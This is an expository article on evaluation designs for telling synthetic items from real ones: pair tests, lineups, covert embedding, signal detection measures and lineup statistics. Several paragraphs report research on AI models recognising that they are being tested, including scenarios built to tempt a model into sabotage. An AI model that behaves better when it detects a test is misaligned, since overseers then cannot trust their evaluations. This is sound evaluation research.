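# Hiding one synthetic item among real ones as an evaluation design

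## What are the designs, and what does each ask of the judge?

People who build or study generative models often need to know how convincing the models' letters, faces, cloned voices and two-sided conversations are. The usual way to find out is to show a synthetic item to a judge, human or machine, and ask whether it is real. The judge may see the item alone, beside a genuine one, or hidden among several genuine ones. Each arrangement gives the judge different information and counts different things as mistakes, so the same item can look excellent under one and poor under another.

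Most of the vocabulary for comparing the designs comes from signal detection theory, which electrical engineers developed in the early 1950s. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* (Düvel and Kopiez, 2022) describes a typical experiment of that time, in which a listener heard either plain noise or noise with a faint tone and had to say whether the tone was there. Detecting a fake is the same kind of problem, with traces of synthetic origin in place of the tone.

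Customer-support chats are a convenient example. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on about 88,000 real conversations between a telecommunications company's customers and support staff. They then had each model generate whole chats, alternating between the customer's and the agent's messages. Suppose an evaluator has one of these synthetic chats, about a router that keeps dropping its connection, and a collection of real chats to place beside it.

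### Seven ways to test one chat

| Design | What the judge sees | What the judge knows | What counts as an error | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-item judgment | One chat, synthetic or real | It could be either; usually not how many are synthetic | Calling a synthetic chat real, or a real chat synthetic | 50% if half the chats are synthetic |
| Pair test | The synthetic chat and one real chat | Exactly one is synthetic | Naming the real chat as the fake | 50% |
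| Lineup | The synthetic chat and five real chats | Exactly one is synthetic | Naming any of the five real chats | 1 in 6 (16.7%) |
| Reversed lineup | One real chat and five synthetic chats | Exactly one is real | Naming a synthetic chat as the real one | 1 in 6 |
| Oddity test | The synthetic chat and five real chats | One differs from the rest, in some unnamed way | Naming any of the five real chats | 1 in 6 |
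| Covert embedding | A stream of real chats with the synthetic one somewhere in it | Not which chat is synthetic, and perhaps not that any is | Letting the synthetic chat pass, or flagging a real one | No fixed level |
| Realism rating | One chat and a scale, such as 0 to 10 | Usually that the chat may be synthetic | No single score is an error | None |

Psychologists also call the single-item judgment a yes–no or A–Not A task. Düvel and Kopiez point out that researchers sometimes mislabel it "two-alternative forced choice" (2AFC) because the judge must choose between two answers. 2AFC is the pair test, where the judge chooses between two items. This mislabeling makes percentages hard to interpret, because only the pair test has a fixed guessing level. If nine in ten chats are real, a judge in a single-item test can score 90% by answering "real" every time.

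In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) ran a pair test with meeting transcripts. Raters saw one excerpt from a real meeting and one from a simulated meeting, and they picked out the synthetic excerpt in 213 of 378 pairs (56.3%), a little better than guessing. Other researchers count the judge's mistakes instead. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a study of cloned speech, reports a "fooling rate", which is the share of pairs in which the listener takes the clone for the real recording. The corresponding figure is called the realism win rate when a language model judges whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. On either measure, a fake that judges can't tell from the real item should score 50%. A higher score means that judges find the fake more realistic than the real item, an effect called hyperrealism.

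The terms "lineup" and "filler", which here means each of the five real chats, come from police practice. By definition, the judge in a lineup is told that exactly one chat is fake. A judge who picks wrong both misses the fake and accuses a real chat. *Towards Better User Studies in Computer Graphics and Vision* (Bylinskii, Herman and colleagues, 2023) describes a looser format in which people see several images at once and select every one that meets some criterion. They may pick none or all of them, so the task is closer to several single-item judgments on one screen.

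A reversed lineup hides one real chat among five synthetic ones. The odds of guessing correctly are still one in six, but the judge can now look for something the synthetic chats share, perhaps the same polite sign-off, and choose the chat that lacks it. In an oddity test, the judge knows only that one chat is different, and might choose a real chat because its customer is the only one who types in capitals. That choice is sensible, but the evaluator must still score it as an error. A low score in an oddity test may therefore mean that the synthetic chat is convincing, or only that the real chats varied a lot.

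For covert embedding, the company could slip the synthetic chat into the queue that its quality reviewers read every day. The reviewers haven't been asked to choose anything, so guessing has no set success rate. The evaluator instead needs to know how often reviewers raise doubts about genuine chats, which blank trials measure by including no synthetic item. The term "embedded-lure design" covers both lineups and covert embedding, since both hide a fake among real items.

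A realism rating also needs a comparison, since a score of 7 for the synthetic chat means little until the evaluator knows how real chats score. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had a language model rate transcripts from 0 to 10, and the model sometimes confidently marked real coding sessions as tests.

### Hits, false alarms and response bias

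If a chat is synthetic, calling it synthetic is a hit and calling it real is a miss. If a chat is real, calling it synthetic is a false alarm and calling it real is a correct rejection. Suppose two judges each read the same 200 chats one at a time, half of them synthetic.

| | Neutral judge | Trusting judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 69 | 31 |
| Misses | 31 | 69 |
| False alarms | 31 | 7 |
| Correct rejections | 69 | 93 |
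| Correct in all | 138 of 200 (69%) | 124 of 200 (62%) |

The two judges are equally good at telling real chats from synthetic ones, even though the neutral judge catches more than twice as many fakes. In signal detection theory, each chat gives the judge an impression of how fake it seems, which we can picture as a point on a line. Real chats scatter around one average and synthetic chats around a higher one. In the simplest version, both scatters are bell-shaped and equally wide. The judge sets a cut-off on the line and calls everything above it synthetic.

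Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. To calculate it, one takes the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, converts each to a position on the standard bell curve (the function z), and subtracts:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Response bias is the placing of the cut-off. Its usual measure is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where zero means no leaning and, with hits defined as above, a positive value means a leaning towards "real". For the neutral judge z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.31) about −0.5, so d′ is 1 and c is 0. For the trusting judge the two values are about −0.5 and −1.5, so d′ is again 1, but c is also 1. Both judges receive equally good evidence. The trusting judge simply demands more of it before making an accusation.

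If an evaluator showed these two people only synthetic chats, the fakes would fool the neutral judge 31% of the time and the trusting judge 69%. Changing the mix can reverse their ranking. In a batch of 100 chats with only ten fakes, the neutral judge gets about 69 right and the trusting judge about 87.

In *AgentDoxx* (2026), evaluators judged real and synthetic interviews one at a time. They called 105 of 150 synthetic interviews real (70%), but they also called 103 of 150 real interviews real (69%). These counts give a d′ of about −0.04 and a c of about 0.5, which means the evaluators could not tell the two kinds apart and had a strong bias towards answering "real". Without the figure for real interviews, the 70% would look like an achievement of the generator. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports that annotators judged simulated customers to be human 80.4% of the time. That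 figure is weak evidence of realism without the rate at which the same annotators judged real customers to be human.

The direction and size of the leaning vary. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found a leaning towards "real" in three untrained groups who judged faces singly, with c between 0.32 and 0.38. In new groups who first had about five minutes of training on the flaws that generators leave behind, c was close to zero. Participants in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) began with the opposite bias, calling 63% of images fake. An evaluator therefore has to measure the bias each time rather than subtract a standard amount. Gray and colleagues' untrained participants of ordinary ability also had a d′ of nearly −0.5, which means that they called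 synthetic faces real more often than they did real faces. This is hyperrealism again, with the response bias already taken out.

### What a forced choice removes, and what it adds

A pair test closes the gap between the neutral judge and the trusting judge. Each compares two chats and names the one that seems more fake. Neither uses a cut-off, and the trusting judge's reluctance to accuse has no effect because one of the two chats must be the fake. With a d′ of 1, both should be right about 76% of the time, according to the figures in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)*. That is higher than the neutral judge's 69% on single chats, even though the judge is no sharper, so percentages from different designs need converting before anyone compares them. A lineup also removes the leaning towards "real", because even a trusting judge must name one of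 the six chats.

Position bias remains, because a judge who cannot decide may favour the left-hand chat, or the second one. Bylinskii and colleagues advise random order, because if a new method's output always appears as image B, people may guess the pattern or get into the habit of clicking B. Randomising stops the preference from helping one side, but it does not restore the lost accuracy. A judge who always picks the left-hand chat scores 50% under random order even if the fake is obvious, so a strong position bias makes fakes look better than they are.

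A fixed order is worse. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, human listeners heard the two clips in random order, but the fooling rate reported for the language-model judge comes from runs with the real clip always first. A model that always called the second clip synthetic would have earned a perfect score. Language-model judges do show position preferences, as Menon found in *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile*.

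In a forced choice, unlike a single-item judgment, the judge also knows that exactly one item is fake and can use that information. If one of two chats contains a rambling complaint about a neighbour's dog that no simulator is likely to produce, the judge can infer that the other is fake, even if nothing in it looks wrong. In a lineup, the judge only has to pick the most suspicious of the six chats, even if none would seem suspicious on its own. A support manager reading the day's chats doesn't know how many are fake. All of them may be real, or several may be synthetic.

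Düvel and Kopiez base the choice of design on how people normally encounter the items. They note that participants in a forced-choice test must know that both kinds of item are always present. In their own study of how real guitar amplifiers sound compared with digital copies, they prefer single items, because a listener normally hears one performance with nothing to compare it to. They think side-by-side comparison may be more natural for tastes or textures.

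A test already differs from ordinary work if the judge knows that fakes are possible. A forensic voice examiner who took part in the study *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) reported that routine casework, which compares recordings to decide whether the same person is speaking, includes no separate test of synthetic origin. For the study, the researchers told the examiner that recordings could be genuine, fully synthetic or partly synthetic. One examiner's account is weak evidence about a profession, but it shows how much even a single-item test can differ from practice.

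Instructions can also tell the judge what sort of difference to look for. Kissane and colleagues told their language-model judge, in a prompt that Menon reproduces, that one transcript came from a setting designed to test an assistant's behaviour and the other from a real user. Menon's own prompt says only that one is from real deployment and the other is synthetic. Both are pair tests in which guessing gives 50% accuracy, but the first prompt gives the judge more information about what to look for.

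An evaluator can mix in blank trials, which contain no synthetic item, and allow the answer "none of these". The judge can then no longer assume that one item is synthetic. They again need a cut-off for how suspicious an item must look before they pick it, and this reintroduces response bias.

### Three questions behind the tests

Much of the disagreement over designs comes from evaluators wanting to know different things. Pair tests and lineups suit an evaluator who wants to know whether anybody could tell the fake apart at all. Covert embedding is better for finding out whether anyone would notice it in use, and ratings for finding out how good it seems. A single-item judgment falls somewhere between a lineup and covert embedding, since the judge knows to look for a fake but not whether there is one.

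Two designs gave different answers on the support chats. Veyret and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, to separate real chats from those of their best simulator, and it was right 97.7% of the time. They also asked 16 volunteers to compare chats two at a time and say which was more realistic. Draws were allowed, and the volunteers weren't told whether either chat was synthetic. When the votes were turned into Elo ratings, the scoring system used for chess players, real chats scored 1111 and the simulator's scored 1103. With only 333 votes spread over five sources of chats, that gap is well within the noise.

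Then they had a language model, gpt-4o-mini, score how coherent the customers were. Real customers averaged 4.52, those played by the best simulator 4.82, and those played by gpt-4o-mini itself 4.98. Yet the classifier identified gpt-4o-mini's chats every time, and the volunteers ranked them last for realism. The scores may partly reflect a model's tendency to rate its own output highly. But I suspect the main reason is that real customers with broken routers are not very coherent, in which case a quality rating rewards the same coherence that makes the fake customers detectable.

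None of these measurements shows whether a reviewer would have noticed the synthetic chat in an ordinary day's queue. Experiments on attention suggest that people can fail to report noticing something yet do better than chance when asked to tell alternatives apart a moment later. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, had people judge the arms of a briefly flashed cross and added an unexpected red line on the last trial. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 71.4% said yes. The researchers then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on, and 87.4% answered correctly. Lucky guesses account for most of the gap between these figures, but 63.6% of the people who had denied noticing anything still chose the right side, where guessing would give 50%.

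A later experiment in the series included blank trials, and 7.2% of people reported something unusual when nothing had appeared. Combined with the hit rate, this gave a c of 0.45, a clear bias towards answering "no, I noticed nothing". Judging support chats is a very different task from spotting a flashed line, but there too a judge who reports nothing may have been cautious or may have failed to notice anything.

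The gap between what is noticed unprompted and what can be detected on request also matters when researchers test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for unprompted remarks about being tested, asked models about a single transcript, and gave them pairs of transcripts in random order. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, working without extended reasoning, mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases, but when asked, it could distinguish the scenarios built to tempt it into sabotage from real use. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on a model's awareness of being tested, and success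 at telling transcripts apart on request as probably closer to an upper bound.

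## How should scores from lineups of different sizes be compared?

A judge will score differently on the same fakes in a pair test and in a lineup of six. To compare the two scores, an evaluator can convert both to d′, the distance in standard deviations between the average real chat and the average synthetic chat. In the simplest model, where real and synthetic chats follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is the same for every design. The formulas below put the average real chat at 0 and the average synthetic chat at d′.

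### One sensitivity, several percentages

A neutral judge who sees one chat at a time puts the cut-off halfway between the average impressions of real and synthetic chats. The judge classifies a synthetic chat correctly unless its impression falls more than d′/2 below the synthetic average. The chance of a correct answer is therefore Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The chance is the same for real chats.

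In a pair test, the judge is right if the synthetic chat gives the stronger impression. The difference between the two impressions averages d′. Because both impressions vary, the difference has a standard deviation of √2 instead of 1, so the chance of a correct answer is Φ(d′/√2).

In a lineup, the synthetic chat has to seem more suspicious than every filler. Suppose its impression is x. Any one real chat falls below x with probability Φ(x), so all N − 1 of them do with probability Φ(x)^(N−1). Averaging over the values that x can take, each weighted by how often a synthetic chat produces it, gives

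share correct = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, evaluated this integral for lineups of up to 1,000 items. For the sizes an evaluator might use, the three formulas give these scores:

| d′ | One chat alone | Pair | Lineup of 3 | Lineup of 4 | Lineup of 6 | Lineup of 20 |
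|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 40% | 36% | 21% | 14% | 8% | 2% |
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 5% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% | 63% | 55% | 45% | 23% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% | 87% | 82% | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 94% | 85% |

With a d′ of 1, the score drops from 76% in pairs to 23% in lineups of 20, even though the fakes and the judge are the same. This happens because the most suspicious real chat is likely to look more suspicious when there are more real chats. Green and Dai found that the suspiciousness of this chat roughly follows a bell curve, so a lineup behaves much like a pair test against one unusually odd real chat. That chat is about 1.16 standard deviations more suspicious than the average real one in a lineup of six, and 2.5 in a lineup of 100.

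A lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the fake is harder to spot. Suppose judges find one generator's chats 70% of the time in pairs and another's 45% of the time in lineups of six. The first generator's chats are harder to spot despite the higher score, with a d′ of 0.74 compared with about 1 for the second's. In lineups of six, judges should find the first generator's chats only about 37% of the time.

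Comparing each score with the guessing rate does not make lineups of different sizes comparable. At a d′ of 1, judges score 1.5 times the guessing rate in pairs, 2.7 times in lineups of six and 4.6 times in lineups of 20. Subtracting the guessing rate leaves 26, 28 and 18 percentage points. Using a fixed target score has the same problem. *ASTEROID*, which describes a tablet test of depth vision, notes that people need a stronger signal to reach 75% correct with four choices than with two. In the model, they need a d′ of about 1.7 with four choices and 0.95 with two.

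Evaluators usually want to go the other way, from a score to d′. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d’ for M-alternative forced choice*, published the standard table for this, and an R function by Knoblauch, in *dprime.mAFC*, does the same job. For lineups of up to about 11 items, Smith (1982), in *Simple algorithms for M-alternative forced-choice calculations*, offers a formula that needs only a pocket calculator. With P as the share correct,

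d′ ≈ K × ln[(N − 1)P / (1 − P)], where K = 0.86 − 0.085 × ln(N − 1)

A score of 45% in lineups of six gives a K of 0.72, a logarithm of 1.41 and a d′ of 1.02. For d′ between 0 and 3, the formula's error is equivalent to at most two percentage points in the score. The error in d′ itself grows when judges are nearly always right, and in pairs it exceeds 0.1 once d′ is above 2.

The raters in *OSynth* picked out the simulated meeting in 56.3% of pairs, which gives a d′ of about 0.22 by the pair formula. In lineups of six, they should succeed about 22% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. This assumes the raters know they are looking for a simulation, since an oddity test on the same transcripts would give a lower score.

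### What a trial is worth when the fake is subtle

Adding fillers makes a lucky guess less likely, so each correct answer is better evidence that the judge can detect the fake. But it also makes correct answers rarer. To see how these two effects trade off, suppose d′ is close to zero, as it was for those meeting transcripts.

The first thing to find is how quickly the score rises as d′ moves away from zero. At d′ = 0 the slope of the lineup integral is ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx. The highest of N draws from a standard bell curve has the density N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1), so the slope equals E/N, where E is the average value of that highest draw. A judge who is guessing gives answers with a variance of (1/N)(1 − 1/N). Statisticians define the information in a trial as the square of the slope divided by the variance:

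information = (E/N)² / [(1/N)(1 − 1/N)] = E² / (N − 1)

With three items, E is 0.846, so the information is 0.846²/2, or 0.358. After n trials, the standard error of d′ is 1/√(n × information). The last two columns below show how much work it takes to reduce the standard error to 0.2.

| Chats in each trial | Information per trial | Information per chat read | Trials needed | Chats read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
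| 2 | 0.318 | 0.159 | 79 | 158 |
| 3 | 0.358 | 0.119 | 70 | 210 |
| 4 | 0.353 | 0.088 | 71 | 284 |
| 5 | 0.338 | 0.068 | 74 | 370 |
| 10 | 0.263 | 0.026 | 95 | 950 |
| 20 | 0.184 | 0.009 | 136 | 2,720 |

Lineups of three or four items give the most information per trial, but a three-item lineup gives only about 12% more than a pair, and a lineup of ten gives less than a pair. Pairs give the most information per chat read. To reach the same precision, a judge has to read about 17 times as much with lineups of 20 as with pairs.

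Which column matters depends on whether synthetic chats or reading time is scarcer. Each trial uses up one synthetic chat, so an evaluator with only 70 of them and plenty of reading time might choose lineups of three. Most evaluators of long texts are short of reading time instead, because a model can write thousands of chats but somebody has to read them.

Single-item judgments provide as much information per chat as pairs do (0.159) if half the chats are synthetic and the judge is neutral. A moderate response bias reduces this only slightly, as long as the evaluator measures the bias. A bias of roughly 0.35, which untrained judges of faces showed in the study by Gray and colleagues, reduces it by about 5%. The main reason to use a forced choice is therefore to remove the bias, since it saves hardly any effort.

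The advantage of a third item grows when the fake is easier to spot. Bi and Kuesten, in *Thurstonian scaling for sensory discrimination methods*, give worked examples with a d′ of about 1. The variance of the estimated d′ is 0.038 with 100 pairs and 0.028 with 100 lineups of three, so each lineup gives about a third more information than a pair. But the lineups use 300 items, and arranging those items as 150 pairs would reduce the variance to 0.025.

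Tests in the food industry are consistent with the calculation. *d' and variance of d' for four-alternative forced choice (4-AFC)* (*Journal of Sensory Studies*, 2010) describes tests with four alternatives as only slightly more powerful than those with two or three for a given d′, and as likely to be of limited use in tasting.

### Obvious fakes and hyperrealistic ones

Large lineups are most useful when the fakes are poor. If two generators produce chats with a d′ of 3 and 4, a judge shown pairs picks out the fake 98.3% and 99.8% of the time, a difference of one or two answers in 100. In lineups of 20, the scores are 84.7% and 97.0%, and 100 trials should be enough to tell the generators apart.

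Spending those 2,000 chats on 1,000 pairs would be less reliable, although in theory it could give the same result, since a large enough sample shows even a difference of 1.5 points. Judges sometimes press the wrong key or stop paying attention, and then they miss even an obvious fake. In earlier work with children, Vancleef, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Two choices good, four choices better*, found lapses on 1% to 2.25% of trials. At that rate, lapses would cause as much of the error in pairs as the fakes themselves, and one tired judge could reverse the ranking of the generators. A gap of 12 points is much safer, provided that reading 20 chats at a time does not make the judge careless.

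Programs also reach the ceiling. Veyret and colleagues' classifier scored 97.7% on support chats, which corresponds to a d′ of about 4 if it had no bias toward either answer and half the chats were synthetic. Its perfect score on gpt-4o-mini's chats sets no upper limit on d′. Ranking each of those chats among 19 or 99 real ones would make a perfect score harder to reach, and fatigue isn't a concern with a program.

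A judge who finds hyperrealistic fakes more convincing than real items becomes harder to distinguish from one who is guessing as the lineup gets larger. At a d′ of −0.5, close to what Gray and colleagues found for synthetic faces, 100 pair tests should give 36 correct answers, where guessing would give 50. That shortfall of 14 is nearly three times the typical chance variation of 5. With 100 lineups of five, the judge should give 10 correct answers where guessing would give 20, a shortfall of 2.4 times the chance variation. With 100 lineups of 20, the figures are 2 and 5, and the shortfall is only about 1.5 times the chance variation, so an evaluator could easily conclude that the judge had been guessing.

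Asking the judge to pick the chat that seems *most real* would leave more room to measure the effect when a fake is picked less often than chance under the original question. A fake with a d′ of −0.5 should then be picked in about 12% of lineups of 20, where chance gives 5%, so the effect would show up as extra choices instead of missing ones. This prediction comes from the same model and assumes that judges can answer the new question as well as the old one.

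### Fakes that differ from one another

So far the whole batch of fakes has had one d′. Real batches are uneven, and an average over pairs can hide this.

Suppose a judge gives every chat a fixed score for how fake it seems and always picks the highest. If a particular synthetic chat outscores a share p of the real chats, the judge picks it with probability p when it is paired with a randomly chosen real chat. In a lineup of N, the synthetic chat has to outscore N − 1 randomly drawn real chats, so the judge picks it with probability p^(N−1).

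Two generators can score the same in pairs but differently in lineups of five. Suppose every chat from the first has p = 0.75. Half the chats from the second contain a blunder that always gives them away (p = 1), and the other half are indistinguishable from real ones (p = 0.5). In pairs, both generators' chats are found 75% of the time. In lineups of five, the first generator's chats are found with probability 0.75⁴, or 32%. The second's are found 53% of the time, the average of 100% for chats with a blunder and 0.5⁴, or 6%, for the rest.

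An evaluator would want to know which of these generators they have, because filtering out the blunders would make the second one undetectable, while the first needs improvement throughout. Comparing the pair score with the score in a lineup of three also measures how much p varies across the fakes. The expected score in a lineup of three is the average of p², so subtracting the square of the pair score gives the variance of p. That is 0.5625 − 0.5625 = 0 for the first generator and 0.625 − 0.5625 = 0.0625 for the second, a standard deviation of 0.25.

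The same argument shows that the conversion to d′ relies heavily on its assumptions. A pair score of 76% converts to a d′ of 1, which predicts a score of 45% in lineups of six. If the judge's scores were fixed and every fake had p = 0.76, the judge would find only 0.76⁵, or 25%, of the fakes. The d′ model predicts more because it assumes that the judge's impressions of the synthetic chats vary, with some well above those of nearly all real chats and others in the middle of them.

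You can't tell from a lineup score where that spread comes from. Suppose the fakes are all equally good but the judge is inconsistent, finding the same chat suspicious one day and harmless the next. If all the variation comes from the judge and the pair score is 75%, the d′ model gives 48% in lineups of five. In an experiment of ordinary size, nobody could distinguish that from the mixed batch's 53%.

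Pair results can distinguish a mixed batch of fakes from uniform fakes with a wavering judge, if the evaluator keeps the results for each item. If each fake is paired with ten different real chats, the judge will identify half the fakes in the mixed batch all ten times and the others about five times. With uniform fakes and a wavering judge, nearly every fake will be identified between five and ten times, with the counts clustered around seven or eight. The ten pairs give an estimate of p for each fake, whereas a lineup gives only a single right or wrong answer.

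A human judge would soon recognise a chat that keeps coming back, so the ten comparisons have to go to different people, whose disagreements make the estimates less precise. A program that judges each pair with no memory of the others avoids this problem. If it also gives numerical scores that don't change from run to run, the evaluator can score every chat once and count how many real chats each fake outscores. Lineups of any size then add no information, because the scores already determine their results.

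### How well the formulas hold up

The conversions assume that impressions of real and synthetic items are equally spread out. *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* gives formulas for unequal spreads and a worked example in which the best possible scores are 74%, 64% and 58% for two, three and four items. If the spreads were equal, a judge who scored 74% with two items would score about 61% with three and 52% with four. Converting the example's scores with the standard table gives a d′ of 0.91 for pairs and 1.09 for lineups of four, which might wrongly suggest that the extra fillers made the judge better at telling real items from synthetic ones.

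Experiments on memory suggest that the assumption of equal spreads can fail. If the spreads were equal, finding one studied item among new ones should be exactly as hard as finding one new item among studied ones. *Does ROC asymmetry reverse when detecting new stimuli?* reports 64.9% correct for the first task and 61.1% for the second. The difference is small, but it is a reason not to treat a lineup and a reversed lineup as interchangeable. Synthetic chats could well be less varied than real ones, or more varied if a generator sometimes breaks down completely.

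Position bias is a bigger problem, even in tests with only two items. In *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008) re-analysed 17 experiments from three laboratories in which people saw or heard two stimuli in succession and said which contained the signal. They also ran an experiment comparing this task with two successive yes–no judgments that had the same timing. They found little evidence that the forced choice is unbiased or that it leaves sensitivity unchanged. The data from their own experiment also led them to reject the √2 relation between single items and pairs, on which the conversion depends.

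*Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) also re-analyses published data and finds that order effects are strong and common. It proposes a model in which the judge is sometimes undecided, as an alternative to one in which the judge always compares impressions but favours one position.

Vancleef and colleagues are less concerned. They accept that position bias contaminates forced-choice results but call its effect on threshold estimates negligible. The two views need not conflict, because a bias that barely changes a threshold estimate can still distort a comparison between designs. For example, a judge with a d′ of 1 might add one standard deviation of suspicion to whichever chat comes first. This judge would be right 92% of the time when the fake comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average, 71%, converts to a d′ of only 0.79.

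The evaluator can correct for this by scoring the two positions separately. Converting each score to a point on the bell curve, as for hits and false alarms, gives 1.41 and 0. Adding these and dividing by √2 recovers the true d′ of 1. Lineups need a more elaborate correction. *Auditory Sketches*, a study of how well people recognise simplified sounds, uses a method by DeCarlo that estimates a separate bias for each of four possible answers. Both corrections require recording where the fake stood in each trial, and the simple one for pairs also assumes that the judge compares impressions instead of giving up and guessing.

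Converted scores can still show that 45% in a lineup of six is not a worse performance than 70% in pairs, but these failures make them too imprecise to rank two generators whose d′ values differ by 0.1. Generators that close should be tested with the same design and the same number of fillers.

### More choices in practice

Several experiments have found that extra alternatives help more than the 12% that theory allows for a subtle fake. Vancleef and colleagues tested the depth vision of 92 children at a science museum. Each child looked for the one picture, out of two or four, in which a square stood out from its background. Thirty trials with four pictures were about as precise as 60 with two. Each four-picture trial took slightly longer, but the whole test was still shorter for the same precision.

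*Spatial four-alternative forced-choice method is the preferred psychophysical method for naive observers* (Jäkel and Wichmann, 2006) also recommends four alternatives for people without practice in such experiments. According to Vancleef and colleagues, Jäkel and Wichmann found that using four patterns was 3.5 times as efficient as using two for measuring sensitivity to contrast, judged by the time needed to narrow the confidence interval.

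Part of that gain comes from how the patterns were shown rather than how many there were. The four patterns appeared together in different places, while the two appeared one after the other. *m-Alternative-Forced-Choice*, an earlier poster by Jäkel, Hill and Wichmann (2004), describes measurements on three people in which the simultaneous layout took only about 60% as long as the sequential one. The researchers also expected it to require less memory. They tried two, four and eight patterns, and found that four fitted their model best while two gave the least bias.

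The experiments also measured a threshold, the weakest signal that people can detect at a set rate, rather than the quality of a fixed fake. In the children's test, a program made the square stand out more or less after each answer. An evaluator with a folder of finished chats can't adjust how realistic the chats are in this way. Even for thresholds, there is no single best number of alternatives, since Vancleef and colleagues cite work by Hou and colleagues in which ten beat two, four, eight and sixteen.

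The biggest difference is what the judges had to look at. A person can take in four small patterns almost at once. Four support chats may run to several pages, and even on one screen the judge has to read them in turn and remember the first while reading the last. The model leaves this out because it assumes d′ is the same however many items there are.

Very little forgetting would cancel the benefit of a larger lineup. The information in a trial depends on the square of the judge's sensitivity, so if sensitivity falls by just over 5% when judges read four chats instead of two, a lineup of four gives less information about a subtle fake than a pair does. With three chats, the break-even loss is about 6%. None of these experiments used long texts, so it is unknown whether real readers lose more than that. An evaluator could find out by giving the same judges the same fakes in both formats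 and comparing the two values of d′.

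## What does it prove if nobody can pick the item out?

Statisticians have worked out in some detail how a lineup can show that an item stands out. An evaluator will want to draw the opposite conclusion, that a synthetic chat is as good as a real one, if judges pick it out of the lineup no more often than they would by guessing.

### One real plot among simulated ones

People see patterns in random noise, so an analyst who notices a trend in a chart needs to know whether chance alone often produces one as striking. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, proposed a check modelled on the police lineup. The analyst states a null hypothesis, for example that two variables are unrelated. A computer simulates data sets, usually 19, in which the hypothesis is true, and plots each the same way as the real data. It places the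 real plot at random among the simulated ones, and someone who hasn't seen the real plot before picks the plot that looks most different.

If the null hypothesis is true, the real plot is one more random plot, and the observer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. A correct pick is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis at the usual 5% level. In the terms used for chats, this is a reversed lineup. *Map Line-ups* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2014) gives a smaller example with six maps of cancer deaths in Texas, five of them simulated as if deaths had no spatial pattern.

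An ordinary statistical test checks for one kind of pattern, which the analyst has to specify in advance. Observers of a lineup can respond to a curve, a cluster or a gap, because they would also have noticed any of these in a simulated plot.

Buja and colleagues trace the idea to 1954, when astronomers tested a theory of how galaxies cluster by comparing a real photographic plate with a simulated one showing about 2,700 imaginary galaxies. With only one simulated plate, they couldn't see how much such plates vary by chance. A lineup shows this variation because it includes 19 simulated plots.

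### Many observers, one lineup

Suppose K observers each see a different lineup of m plots, and x of them pick the real one. The p-value is the probability of at least that many correct picks if everyone is guessing:

p = Σ C(K, i) (1/m)^i (1 − 1/m)^(K−i), summed from i = x to K

If three observers each choose independently and at random from 20 plots, the probability that at least two pick the real one is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.007. For ten of 30 observers, *vinference*, a software package for such experiments, gives a probability of about one in a million.

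The formula fails if all 30 observers look at the same 20 plots. One plot may contain a stray point by chance, and everyone who notices it will pick that plot. If that plot is the real one, ten correct picks may all be due to the same stray point.

*Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference* (Vanderplas, Röttger and colleagues, 2021) allows for some plots drawing more picks than others by giving each plot in a lineup its own chance of being picked. These chances follow a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α is small when a few plots attract most of the picks. At an α of 0.1, two observers of the same lineup choose the same plot 37% of the time even if there is nothing to find, compared with 5% if they choose independently. Ten picks out of 30 then have a p-value of about 0.05 instead of one in a million. Recruiting more people barely helps, since 100 picks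 out of 300 would also give about 0.05.

The correction is often large. Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2014), in *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference*, showed 72 people a plot of the 2012 US presidential election results among 19 plots simulated from the polls. Twelve picked the real results. The simple formula gives a p-value of about 0.0002, but the researchers' adjusted value is 0.0077. In *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), 11 of 73 observers picked the real plot. The simple formula gives about 0.001, but the reported p-value is 0.0171.

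Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read*, suggest showing each observer different simulated plots as a partial solution. The observers still share the real plot, which may also look odd by accident. Someone testing a generator can avoid both problems by using a new synthetic chat and new fillers in every lineup. This also makes the result apply to the generator instead of to one chat.

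### When guessing beats 1 in 20

The formula also assumes that a guess succeeds one time in m. Suppose the synthetic chat is about a faulty router, and only four of its 19 fillers are about routers and the rest about bills. A judge who has heard that the generator simulates technical faults can ignore the billing chats and guess among the five router chats. Over 30 such lineups, this judge should be right about six times without detecting anything synthetic, and the formula would give that result a p-value of 0.003.

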